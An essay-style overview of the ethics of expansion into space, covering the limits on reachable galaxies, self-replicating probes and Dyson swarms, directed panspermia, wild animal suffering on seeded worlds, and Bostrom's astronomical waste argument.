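# Should life from Earth spread through the universe, and what should it spread? Quantity, quality and the value of expansion

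## What could be reached, and what "filling the universe" could mean

The ethics of expansion concerns whether life from Earth, or machines it has made, should spread beyond the solar system, and what they should make or protect where they arrive. It is mostly moral philosophy, but it draws on cosmology to estimate how far anything from Earth could travel and on speculative engineering to estimate how hard the trip would be.

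People who favour expansion disagree about its purpose. Some want living things of any kind in as many places as possible. Others care about happy lives, but disagree over whether to aim for the greatest number of them or the best ones. Some critics think expansion would do more harm than good, mainly by multiplying suffering. Whichever view is right, on the standard picture of the cosmos the number of galaxies that life from Earth could reach is finite and shrinking.

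### Why there is a limit

Space is expanding. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together in a cluster of 55 galaxies called the Local Group, but every other group is moving away from it, and more distant groups recede faster. The expansion is also accelerating, and astronomers call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy.

The expansion of space limits how far even light can travel. Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to today, so that a is now 1. In a short time dt, light moves a distance c·dt, where c is the speed of light. On a map showing the galaxies at today's distances, it advances only c·dt/a(t), because those distances have since grown by a factor of a(t). On the standard model, lengths will eventually double about every 12 billion years. If they did so from now on, light leaving Earth today would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the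 first 12 billion years, half of that in the next 12 billion, a quarter in the next, and so on. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never exceed it.

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, does the full calculation, which also includes the gravitational pull of matter, and gets 16.5 billion light years. A ball of that radius around the Earth holds everything that anyone here could still affect. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, enough to support far more lives than Earth has ever held. The galaxy count is uncertain because nobody knows how many faint galaxies there are. The ball contains less than 5% of the galaxies now observable. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph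 are already past the boundary.

The reachable universe, the region a probe leaving now at near light speed could eventually get to, is almost as large as this ball. Slower probes could reach much less matter, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A probe with a top speed of a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much. Even at light speed, getting to half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe.

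Each year the radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year, and about three galaxies, roughly one part in 5 billion of the total, move permanently out of reach. Delay therefore makes little difference unless it is very long. In Ord's table, waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years about 2%, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would still be reachable.

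So Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the craft, the odds of surviving to launch or the quality of what people build by more than one part in 5 billion. The case for haste is no stronger in absolute numbers, because an improvement of that size across 20 billion galaxies is worth as much as the few galaxies lost to the delay.

All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant, which is less secure than it looked when Ord wrote. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, reviews results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large galaxy survey. He finds that the survey mildly disagrees with measurements of the ancient background radiation if dark energy is constant, and that a varying dark energy fits better. This preference depends on which data sets are included, and small errors in the calibration of exploding stars could shift it.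 A bolder claim, published in November 2025, was that the expansion of the universe is already slowing down. Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton led a rebuttal, which Space.com covered in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026). The debate continues, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, still mentions a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse.

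Modest changes in dark energy would not change Ord's picture much, because only a finite number of galaxies would be reachable as long as the acceleration lasts. If the acceleration stopped permanently and space kept expanding gently, the limit would disappear and a traveller could in principle pass any number of galaxies. Ord doubts that this would mean unlimited resources, because most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived and other civilisations would presumably be spreading too. If the universe instead collapsed, the limit would be time rather than distance.

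### Probes, collectors and a dismantled planet

The usual proposal for reaching several billion galaxies is to send self-replicating probes, because sending a fleet of settlers to each galaxy would be hopeless. Such a probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a machine that can build things on arrival, including copies of itself, using whatever rock and sunlight it finds. One probe per galaxy would be enough, since its copies could go on to the galaxy's stars.

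*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the best-known attempt to estimate the resources such a project would need. Armstrong and Sandberg worked at the same institute as Ord, and their main subject was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. If humans could reach other galaxies with fairly few resources, aliens in millions of galaxies could do the same, which makes it more puzzling that we haven't seen any. The paper uses "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Its conclusions depend mostly on two assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that any task people or machines can do can be fully automated.

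Their payload, the part that copies itself, has a mass of 30 grams. They base that figure on biology, where an acorn of about a gram can turn soil, air and sunlight into an oak that makes more acorns. Their cautious upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design for a self-copying spacecraft.

Launching billions of these takes a great deal of energy, and the obvious source is the Sun. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and together catch much of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg would build one from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material is usable for collectors.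 Making the collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years. They then beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging.

The strength of this feedback loop is easy to underestimate. On those figures, the first square kilometre of collectors lifts roughly 30 kilograms a second. Over five years, that is enough material for more than 600 square kilometres of new collectors at the thickness Armstrong and Sandberg assume (about half a millimetre of iron). Six rounds of multiplying by about 600 would surround the Sun. In their simulation, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The speed depends much more on whether the collectors can power the building of more collectors than on any single number in the calculation. If each round took fifty years instead of five, surrounding the Sun would take about three centuries.

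The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, so the probes need no fuel of their own to accelerate. They still need fuel to stop, which limits their speed. Stopping 30 grams from 99% of light speed takes an antimatter rocket of a few kilograms, while a fission rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each engine with a speed from which it can stop the probe. To allow for collisions with dust, they assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest. The launch times below assume that the swarm's whole output goes into the launch.

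| Engine for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass with 30 g payload | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

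The six hours in the title are the launch time in the fusion case. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies and partly because these probes coast, losing speed as space expands. After landing, a replicator would take apart a local planet, build another swarm and send probes to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of copies would cover nearly everything. Construction would take a few decades, launching a few hours, and the flight millions or billions of years.

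Hardly any of this technology exists. Fission, solar power and electromagnetic launchers are real at small scales, but nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams. Nobody has mined another planet or run an industry without people. Fusion rockets, antimatter rockets and launchers that could bring tonnes of machinery to half the speed of light exist only as designs. No device has worked after lying dormant for a million years. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that self-replication, construction on this scale and near-light-speed craft are beyond present human ability, but claim that they violate no known law of physics.

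Some of these gaps matter more than others. Poor solar collectors would only lengthen the timetable in proportion. The heavy payload turns hours into millennia, which is still short compared with the flight time. The assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust are much more fragile, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge, because small errors in them compound. The number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. At 99% of light speed and the greatest range, it is about 31. With ten times as much dust, it would be 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion probes for a single galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that this much dust would make travel beyond the Local Group "problematic". The case for reaching other stars in the Milky Way is therefore more secure than the case for reaching billions of galaxies.

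A finished swarm would also give its owner nearly all of the Sun's power, which would create a political problem well before the swarm affected anything beyond the solar system.

### Four things to fill it with

A civilisation could reach a galaxy without filling it. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine one that sends "police probes" everywhere only to stop anyone else from settling, and otherwise leaves the galaxies as they were. People who want more than this may want any of four things, and the words "life" and "flourishing" tend to obscure the differences between them.

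The most inclusive aim is to spread living things, meaning organisms that take in energy, maintain themselves and reproduce. A microbial mat, the slimy layer of bacteria that grows on wet rock, is alive, but it has no nervous system and there is little reason to think it feels anything. A galaxy of such mats would quite possibly contain nothing that feels. Biocentrists, who hold that living things have value in themselves whether or not they feel anything, could still count it a success.

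A narrower aim is to fill the universe with sentient beings, meaning beings that can feel such things as pain and pleasure. But an animal dying slowly of a parasite is sentient, and its situation is bad because it can feel. Worlds full of sentient beings could therefore be good or bad places to live, and settlers who copied Earth's ecosystems in full would copy the parasites too.

Filling the universe could also mean filling it with beings whose lives go well. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, not how useful or admirable that life is to others. A being may have welfare without being biologically alive. A digital mind, meaning a program running on a computer, that feels and is content would have no cells or metabolism, so it would not be alive by the usual biological criteria, yet its existence would be going well for it. Whether software could feel anything is an open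 question. If it can, "spreading life" poorly describes what someone who cares about welfare wants, and a swarm of computers might serve that purpose better than a forest.

The last candidate is whatever has value in itself, not just as a means to something else. Welfarism is the view that only the welfare of beings whose lives can go well or badly has such value. Its opponents sometimes give the example of a beautiful work of art that nobody will ever see, such as a sculpture that a machine carves on a dead planet before breaking down. The sculpture isn't alive, feels nothing and benefits no one. Anyone who still thinks the universe is a little better for containing it believes in value without welfare. A welfarist will reply that people who think this are still imagining someone looking at the sculpture, and that without a spectator there is nothing to care about.

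Even people who agree that welfare is what matters have to say what it consists of, and philosophers usually work with three accounts. On the experience account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, with more pleasure and less suffering. On the preference account, it goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want, whether or not that brings pleasure. On the objective-list account, certain things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life better even for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them.

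On Earth the three accounts mostly agree, since people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them, but they could disagree about designed minds. Suppose the contented program spends its whole existence in a simulated world, among simulated friends who feel nothing, and never finds out. On the experience account, its life could hardly go better. On the preference account, how well its life goes depends on whether it wanted real friends or only the feeling of having them. On most versions of the objective list, its life lacks something important, and the same would be true of each of the trillions of copies that a Dyson swarm could run.

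## Is life valuable in itself? The test case of seeding other planets

The philosopher's example of a galaxy of microbial mats could become real, because people may soon be able to start one. Directed panspermia means sending microbes to lifeless worlds in the hope that life will take hold there. The microbes feel nothing, and the senders will die long before anything grows, so they can't be doing it for the microbes' comfort or their own benefit. They must value either life itself or what the microbes might evolve into.

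Biocentrists value the microbes for their own sake, so they have an obvious reason to seed other planets. Ecocentrists most value whole living systems, such as a forest, or all of Earth's life together with its air, water and soil. They will want to know what kind of living world would result. Welfarists care only about the welfare of any creatures that later evolve from the microbes.

### What a seeding mission would look like

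Seeding another planetary system would be much easier than settling it, since spores need no air or food on the way. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, Soryl and Sandberg's *To seed or not to seed* (2025) considers a one-kilogram container sufficient. It would hold freeze-dried bacterial spores in sheaths that block ultraviolet light and dissolve in water. When dried and frozen, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can survive a radiation dose of 140 kilograys, as much as natural background radiation on Earth delivers in hundreds of millions of years. A simple mechanism that opens as it warms near a star could release the spores without electronics.

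Such a mission could be fast or slow. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes a fast one, in which lasers push a light probe to high speed and a magnetic or electric sail slows it down at the other end. A slow mission could put microbes into a comet that is already leaving the solar system. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) describes a paper in which McKay, Davies and Worden worked out this idea. A metre of ice cuts the radiation dose by a factor of about 100,000, and microbes inside the comet might stay viable for tens or hundreds of millions of years. The comet could deliver them without hitting a planet, because it would shed dust as it passed a star, and grains large enough to carry microbes can be small enough to drift into an atmosphere without burning up. A comet moving as fast as 2I/Borisov, an interstellar comet that passed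 through the solar system, would take about 40,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri.

Microbes could also be sent to a star-forming cloud, where one delivery might reach many young planetary systems. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) points out that reaching a cloud also takes less precise navigation than reaching a planet. Nobody knows whether the microbes would establish themselves after any of these journeys.

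### Mautner's argument from belonging to life

The chemist Michael Mautner has advocated seeding since the 1970s. Mautner (2009), in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, gives it a philosophical basis, which comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Life is unique in nature. Even the simplest cell contains thousands of complex molecules that work together, and life can exist only because several seemingly independent physical laws fit together in just the right way.
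2. All known life is one family. Every cell uses DNA to make proteins that help copy the DNA, and all organisms on Earth descend from a common ancestor.
3. Organisms act as if their purpose were to survive and reproduce. Mautner holds that if two things are identical in everything observable, they are identical in fact, so he concludes that survival and reproduction really are the purpose of life.
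4. Humans belong to life and share its purpose.
5. Humans should therefore safeguard life and spread it.

Mautner calls the expansive version of this view panbiotic ethics. Its goal is to maximise life across space and time, which he proposes to measure in kilogram-years, the mass of living matter multiplied by the years it exists. He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support 3 × 10^30 kilogram-years of life before the Sun dies, and that the whole galaxy could support 3 × 10^48 if about ten billion people lived off its matter for 10^37 years.

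The argument fails when it moves from how organisms behave to what people should do. A dividing bacterium copies itself without helping life in general, and it will starve out a rival species if it can. If behaviour revealed a purpose, each organism's purpose would be to spread its own descendants, which is a poor basis for a duty to life as a whole. Sharing a tendency also doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, and people who choose not to have children aren't failing as living things. Mautner concedes that all ethics is subjective and claims only that science can give it rational support. His premises might then persuade someone who already cares about life to care about all of it, but they give nobody else a reason to care about life.

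A thought experiment that Sivula adapts from the philosopher Richard Routley gives biocentrists a better argument. The last person on Earth knows that every other living thing will die painlessly soon after her. She could save some fragments of life with a fair amount of effort, but she doesn't bother. Her choice harms no humans, since none will exist, but Sivula expects most people to think she did wrong. If they are right, life has some value apart from its use to humans.

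How far this example supports biocentrism depends on what the fragments are. If she could have saved whales and chimpanzees, a welfarist may also condemn her, because those animals could have gone on to live good lives. The example supports biocentrism only if all she could have saved was something like a jar of bacteria, with no prospect of anything else evolving from it, and far fewer people are likely to feel strongly about that case.

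Mautner values life that reproduces through genes and proteins, which excludes machines. He thinks that replacing humans with robots would eliminate life, and that control must therefore stay with biological brains. His total of living matter, counted by weight, would include pond scum but not a digital mind that thought and felt as richly as any person.

### Owe's case for whole living worlds

Andrea Owe, an environmental philosopher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wants life from Earth to spread but thinks microbes are a poor way to do it. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) places value mainly in the ecosphere, which is the whole of Earth's living and non-living systems, including their history and everything they may still become. Owe holds that individual organisms and their wellbeing also have value in themselves, at a lower level.

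Her main reason is that the parts of the ecosphere are so interdependent that it is hard to single out one, such as humans or sentient animals, as the only thing that matters. She also argues from humility. Moral concern for animals has grown over recent decades and might extend to plants in a century or two, so people planning for the distant future should err on the side of including too much.

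Owe then gives three reasons for spreading the ecosphere as well as valuing it. A single planet is vulnerable to catastrophe, and the Sun will eventually make this one uninhabitable. A valuable thing is worth just as much in another place or age, so expansion would allow far more value than Earth ever could. And people should want living worlds to flourish, not merely exist. Seeding might be enough for life to continue, but life would have to start again from almost nothing in a hostile place. Owe would rather transform some planets, or build large habitats, and stock them with working ecosystems that include people, while leaving billions of other planets alone. She imagines a universe of many Earth-like worlds, each different from the original.

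The argument from interdependence is weaker than it looks. A city depends on its sewers, but few people think sewers have value in themselves. A welfarist can agree that people and animals need a functioning ecosystem, and protect it for their sake. The appeal to humility is stronger, because even someone who doubts that ecosystems matter in themselves has reason to give them some weight. But humility about what matters is also a reason to worry about the animals in those ecosystems. Owe lists reducing their suffering among the challenges of copying Earth, but she doesn't say how much suffering would make a varied and beautiful world not worth creating.

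### When would seeding be worth it?

Sivula, a philosopher at the University of Turku, examines which assumptions the case for seeding needs. He starts with what he calls the favourable case. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but some red dwarf stars will shine for trillions. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it doesn't. Life may be rare in our galaxy. Humanity also faces existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, so it may not have a billion years in which to act. Together these premises give humanity a prima facie duty to spread life, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it.

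The case depends heavily on the claims that life is valuable and that it may be rare, so Sivula examines how changing each claim affects the case. He considers anthropocentrism, on which only humans have value in themselves, and two kinds of biocentrism. Strong biocentrists value all living things. Weak biocentrists value only the more complex ones, which could mean anything from cells with a nucleus to intelligent beings. His answers are summarized below.

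| View | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | All kinds of life are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Weak case; the money might do more good if spent on human survival | Weak case | Weak case |
| Weak biocentrism | Strong case, if the aim is for complex life to evolve | Strong case, with the same aim | Weak case, unless life descended from Earth's has special value |
| Strong biocentrism | Very strong case | Good case, if the diversity of life matters | Unclear: pointless if the galaxy already has plenty of life, good if more is always better |

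On the views considered so far, seeding would at worst mostly waste money, and where the case for it is strong, the gain could last for billions of years. Someone who can't tell which view is right, or how common life is, therefore seems to have good reason to try. Sivula draws this conclusion provisionally, then considers two objections that could make seeding much worse than a waste of money.

One risk of seeding other planets is that the microbes might destroy life that is already there. McKay, Davies and Worden point out that nobody can prove a planet lifeless. Native organisms might be too scarce or unfamiliar for instruments to detect, and the newcomers could starve them by taking their resources. A comet might also seed its target and then drift on to an inhabited system. Sivula thinks careful targeting could reduce the danger. The senders could choose very young planets, or planets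 of red dwarfs where early oxygen may have prevented life from starting but would not stop it from thriving later. Probes could also look for signs of life on arrival and abort the mission if they found any.

Mautner is less worried. He writes that if the microbes do meet other organisms, the two may merge and produce new biology, so life will benefit in either case. That might satisfy someone who values the total amount of living matter, but it is much less convincing for anyone who values diversity. Life with a second, independent origin would be about as different from Earth's as any we could find, and microbes from Earth might wipe it out. Still, the danger of contamination and the case for seeding both depend on how common life is, which is unknown. If life is very rare, the microbes are unlikely to harm any, and if it is common, there is less reason to send them.

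### Wild animals on seeded worlds

The other objection is that some of the microbes' descendants might evolve into beings that can feel, with nobody to look after them. For welfarists, seeding would matter only if such beings evolved, but then it could matter enormously.

On Earth, most animals never reach adulthood, as Sivula notes, quoting the philosopher Oscar Horta. A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a breeding season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. So if a trout lays 6,000 eggs in her life, about 5,998 of them die before breeding. Many die before they can feel anything, but those that live long enough to feel will mostly starve or be eaten. If their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, and if there are thousands of them for every survivor, suffering could outweigh pleasure in wild nature as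 a whole. The same might happen on a seeded planet for billions of years.

O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that suffering is common on Earth because of general features of natural selection, which would operate on any seeded planet too. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned draft from 2025, adds a possible mechanism. Animals that feel pain learn to avoid injury, illness and predators, and so leave more descendants. Some evidence suggests that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward. If so, evolution might well produce pain again, even in animals that looked nothing like those on Earth.

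The evidence that suffering outweighs pleasure in the wild is much weaker than the evidence that most young animals die. Nobody knows whether a newly hatched fish feels anything, or how to weigh a few minutes of its distress against a survivor's years of feeding and breeding. The draft cites several researchers, including Heather Browning and Walter Veit, whose work gives some support to a more cheerful view, though its author finds their arguments weak. Sivula treats the question as open. Life on another planet might also evolve differently, and sentience may never appear there.

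O'Brien also compares the senders to parents, an argument that doesn't require adding up pleasure and pain. People who create a sentient being owe it certain things, including, O'Brien suggests according to the draft, a reasonable chance of flourishing. Someone who launches a capsule of spores can't give that to animals that will exist a billion years later and light years away. Even if the happy animals on a seeded planet outnumbered the miserable ones, the senders would have abandoned all of them in advance. The argument is only as strong as the comparison with parents, and it is a stretch to hold someone responsible for a microbe's distant descendants. But some missions are explicitly meant to produce animals. Mautner himself suggests sending hardy plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals to help complex life develop.

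If it would be wrong to create wild animals elsewhere, it doesn't follow that people ought to wipe out the ones on Earth, though a common reply is that it does. As the draft points out, one can condemn people who have a child they intend to abandon without wanting anyone to kill orphans. Animals that already exist mostly try to stay alive, and killing them would wrong them in a way that never creating them would not.

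### Why people on both sides advise waiting

Soryl and Sandberg disagree about the underlying ethics but, unusually, agree about what to do. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg writes that one of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism. He accepts that, on the biocentric view, humanity should seed other worlds if it can. But on the welfarist view, evolution might turn a dead and peaceful planet into a "suffering machine". Seeding many planets would then create what he and Soryl call a suffering risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

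They also calculate that the three galaxies that slip out of reach each year contain about a billion potentially habitable planets. That is a tiny share of everything reachable. On Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion a year, a pause of 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of the total. The loss matters only for very fast probes, because the cheap, slow missions could never have reached those galaxies. A comet at Borisov's speed would need 500 million years just to cover the radius of the Milky Way.

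Soryl and Sandberg weigh this small loss against three dangers of going ahead now. People don't know what would evolve or which moral view is right. They may be unable to undo a successful seeding. And no global body coordinates who may attempt it, although Sandberg expects missions to become affordable for small countries and even wealthy individuals. Soryl and Sandberg therefore propose a moratorium until people can predict the long-term results well enough to make a decision that is justified under more than one moral view.

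A welfarist has clear reason to agree. A biocentrist can agree too, because humanity can still seed planets after a pause but may be unable to stop the consequences of a launch. Someone who is fairly confident that life has value in itself should still allow for being wrong, and research might show how to start a biosphere with less misery in it. Sivula independently gives much the same advice. He thinks humanity should abstain for now, but he would regard the case for seeding as robust if research showed that life is rare, that the microbes would threaten nothing local and that suffering would probably not dominate.

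Waiting is only safe, though, if humanity survives the wait, so a committed biocentrist may think the moratorium goes too far. According to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg want it to cover the development of the technology as well as its use. If a catastrophe then threatened all life on Earth, nobody would have a capsule ready. A biocentrist would prefer to build the capsules and agree to launch them only as a last resort. The philosopher Tony Milligan, whom Sivula cites, takes the related position that the greater the danger to humanity, the less certainty people should demand before they send anything. But once a capsule exists, someone impatient could launch it without an emergency, which is presumably why a welfarist would rather not have it built.

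### A billion planets of bacteria

If value depends on the quantity of living matter, a biocentrist should prefer a billion planets of bacteria to one planet of people. Even if each bacterial planet carried only a millionth as much living matter as the planet of people, the billion together would carry a thousand times as much. Counting organisms instead of kilograms would favor the bacteria even more, since a single human body contains trillions of them.

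Mautner would probably resist this, because he also says that the quality of life matters and that people may wish to maximise conscious life. But he presents this as a human preference, and it doesn't follow from his premises, in which a bacterium belongs to life as fully as a person does. A weak biocentrist can say that people are worth far more than microbes, but if each bacterial planet has some value and the values add up, enough of them will still outweigh the people. To avoid this, the biocentrist has to say that no amount of microbial life could equal a world of people, or that each additional planet of bacteria adds less value than the one before.

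The idea of diminishing value is plausible, since the billionth microbial planet seems to add little. Accepting it would also shrink the project, because a few well-chosen worlds would provide most of the value, and Mautner himself thinks that seeding a few hundred systems would be enough to secure life. Owe can answer the question more easily than either kind of biocentrist, because she values diverse, flourishing worlds more than quantity. Her judgment of the planet of people would still depend on whether it had forests.

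If microbes feel nothing and nothing else will ever evolve from them, a welfarist must be indifferent between a microbial universe and a sterile one, which many people find hard to accept. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, whom Sivula also discusses, asks whether you would destroy a living planet or a lifeless one if you had to choose, and he expects most people to spare the living one.

A welfarist can explain that reaction without giving up welfarism. People who picture a living planet tend to picture what might come of it, or the scientists who would love to study it. To remove those thoughts, suppose the planet holds only bacteria, no one will ever visit it, and its star will explode and sterilise it next year. Anyone who still thinks it would be bad to destroy the planet now has a biocentric intuition. But that intuition seems weak, because it is hard to believe that one person ought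 to put up with a week of toothache to spare the bacteria for that last year. An intuition that weak might settle a choice between two otherwise equal planets, but it could hardly justify a project that might cause billions of years of animal suffering.

There is also a small chance that microbes feel something. Owe strongly suspects that sentience extends through much of the natural world. If bacteria are sentient, welfarists would have to count them, and their numbers would be overwhelming. But nobody has any idea whether a bacterium's life would be pleasant or unpleasant on the whole, so this possibility gives no clear reason to prefer a microbial universe to a sterile one, or the reverse.

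A welfarist's main reason to care about microbes is that minds may evolve from them, as every mind on Earth did. This makes microbes valuable only if the lives that follow are good. Nobody knows how likely a seeded planet is to produce a civilisation, or how much good that civilisation would do. An optimist might guess that one planet in a thousand will produce one, and that it will do a million times as much good as the harm suffered by the planet's wild animals. The expected benefit would then be a thousand times the expected harm. But a civilisation could also add to the suffering. A welfarist who wants more good lives also doesn't have to rely on evolution to produce them. People could settle new worlds, or send machines to prepare them, and try to make sure that whoever lives there has a good life from the start.

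## The argument that delay and extinction waste astronomical value

If good lives are what matter, and more of them would be better, every star that shines on nobody is a missed opportunity. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom built an argument about humanity's priorities on this thought. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Stars are burning and usable energy is running down, whether or not anyone makes use of it.
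2. An advanced civilisation could use these resources to support a vast number of lives worth living.
3. The value of those lives adds up. One person's happiness doesn't count for less because many other people are happy too.
4. A life counts for as much in a million years as it does today.
5. So every year that passes before humanity expands costs an enormous amount of value.
6. If humanity never expands, almost all of the value is lost, which is far worse than losing a few years of it.
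7. People who want to do the most good should therefore care more about whether expansion ever happens than about how soon.

The argument fits best with the total view, on which a population's value is the sum of the welfare in it. Bostrom thinks it also works for people who value friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as a good part of what they value adds up across people and doesn't count for less when it comes later.

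### Counting the lives

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own, and puts it at 10^13 stars. He assumes that each star could power a planet-sized computer doing 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The number of minds that could run at once is then

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

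The figure for computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript about a machine that nobody knows how to build, and the estimate also assumes that simulated minds can feel. Bostrom therefore adds a more cautious estimate, which assumes 10 billion biological people around each star. There would then be 10^23 people alive at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion (10^13) lives.

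Both numbers are estimates of how many people could live. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tries to estimate how many we should expect. If humanity stays on Earth, he expects it to last about a million years, a typical span for a mammal species, with 11 billion lives a century. The total would be about a thousand times the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. His estimates for larger territories assume that humanity settles them.

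| Territory | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar system | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry estimates that each star could support far more biological people than Bostrom's figure, because he assumes they live in space habitats that use all of the star's light. He is more cautious about digital minds. He assumes they get 1% of the light and use 20 watts each, which gives a hundredth of Bostrom's number.

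Some of these figures are inconsistent. Newberry says he multiplies the solar system's capacity by the number of stars to get the Milky Way's, which should give about 10^30 lives a century, but he reports 10^25. He also describes a sceptic who gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the solar system, no chance of going further, and a trillionth of future resources going to digital minds. Newberry puts this sceptic's expected number of future lives at 10^28, but the inputs multiply out to about 10^23. Even the lower number is a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. But almost all of it depends on the 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the solar system, and without that chance the sceptic would expect only 10^14 lives.

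### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argues that preventing extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though every second of delay loses 10^29 potential lives, because extinction would eliminate the whole future and not just the small part lost to delay.

Suppose that a civilisation that spreads through space will last T years and produce value V each year, and that humanity has a probability p of getting that far. The expected value of the future is pVT. A delay of d years loses pVd, while raising p by one percentage point gains 0.01VT. These are equal when

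d = 0.01T ÷ p.

If T is a billion years and p is close to 1, the break-even delay is 10 million years. If p is a half, it is 20 million, because the same percentage point is then a larger share of humanity's chances. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". Nobody is likely to delay expansion by more than decades or centuries, so he calls reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians.

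The result holds with Ord's estimate that one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies is lost each year, a rate at which losing 1% would take about 50 million years. Strictly, we should also count the starlight lost as the stars still within reach burn. If the usable starlight lasts ten billion years, the combined loss is three parts in 10 billion a year, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 33 million years.

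But waiting can itself be dangerous. If humanity runs a 0.1% risk of extinction in each year it waits, the expected loss from that risk is about five million times the loss from galaxies that move out of reach in the same year. The argument therefore provides almost no reason to hurry for its own sake, but it could still support hurrying if an advanced civilisation would be much safer than ours.

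### Would the lives be good, and would anyone miss them?

Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that the future lives would be worth living. Most people already think typical human lives are, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably give everyone at least tolerable conditions. But it might not do so. Rich countries could easily afford decent lives for their farm animals, and mostly don't provide them. If the average future life were bad, then by the same multiplication each second of delay would prevent an astronomical amount of misery.

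On the total view, preventing extinction is therefore good only if the future is likely to contain more good than bad. Bostrom's conclusion is a little less vulnerable to this objection than it seems, because he defines existential risk to include outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently ruins its prospects. Someone who fears a miserable galactic empire can agree that reducing existential risk should take priority, and work on preventing that empire.

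A more basic objection is that nobody is worse off if these lives never happen. Someone who dies young loses the years they would have had, but if a person is never conceived, nobody exists to suffer the loss. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how our actions affect people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction would still be terrible for the people alive at the time. Bostrom, writing when there were about six billion people, supposes that each would lose an average of 40 years. That makes 240 billion years of life, a loss he puts in the same broad range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction is one important cause among several, unless people now alive could live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies themselves.

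Defenders of the total view can reply that they claim only that a world with more happy people in it is better, not that possible people have a right to exist. They can also argue that the person-affecting view has trouble explaining why some policies are wrong. As Bostrom notes, almost anything we do on a large scale changes which sperm meets which egg, and so which people are born. Suppose a government adopts a cheap energy policy that will poison people 500 years from now. If those people would never have been born under a cleaner policy, and their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. Most of us still think it was wrong. This example gives us a good reason to care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but a weaker reason to care how many of them there are, which Bostrom's argument requires.

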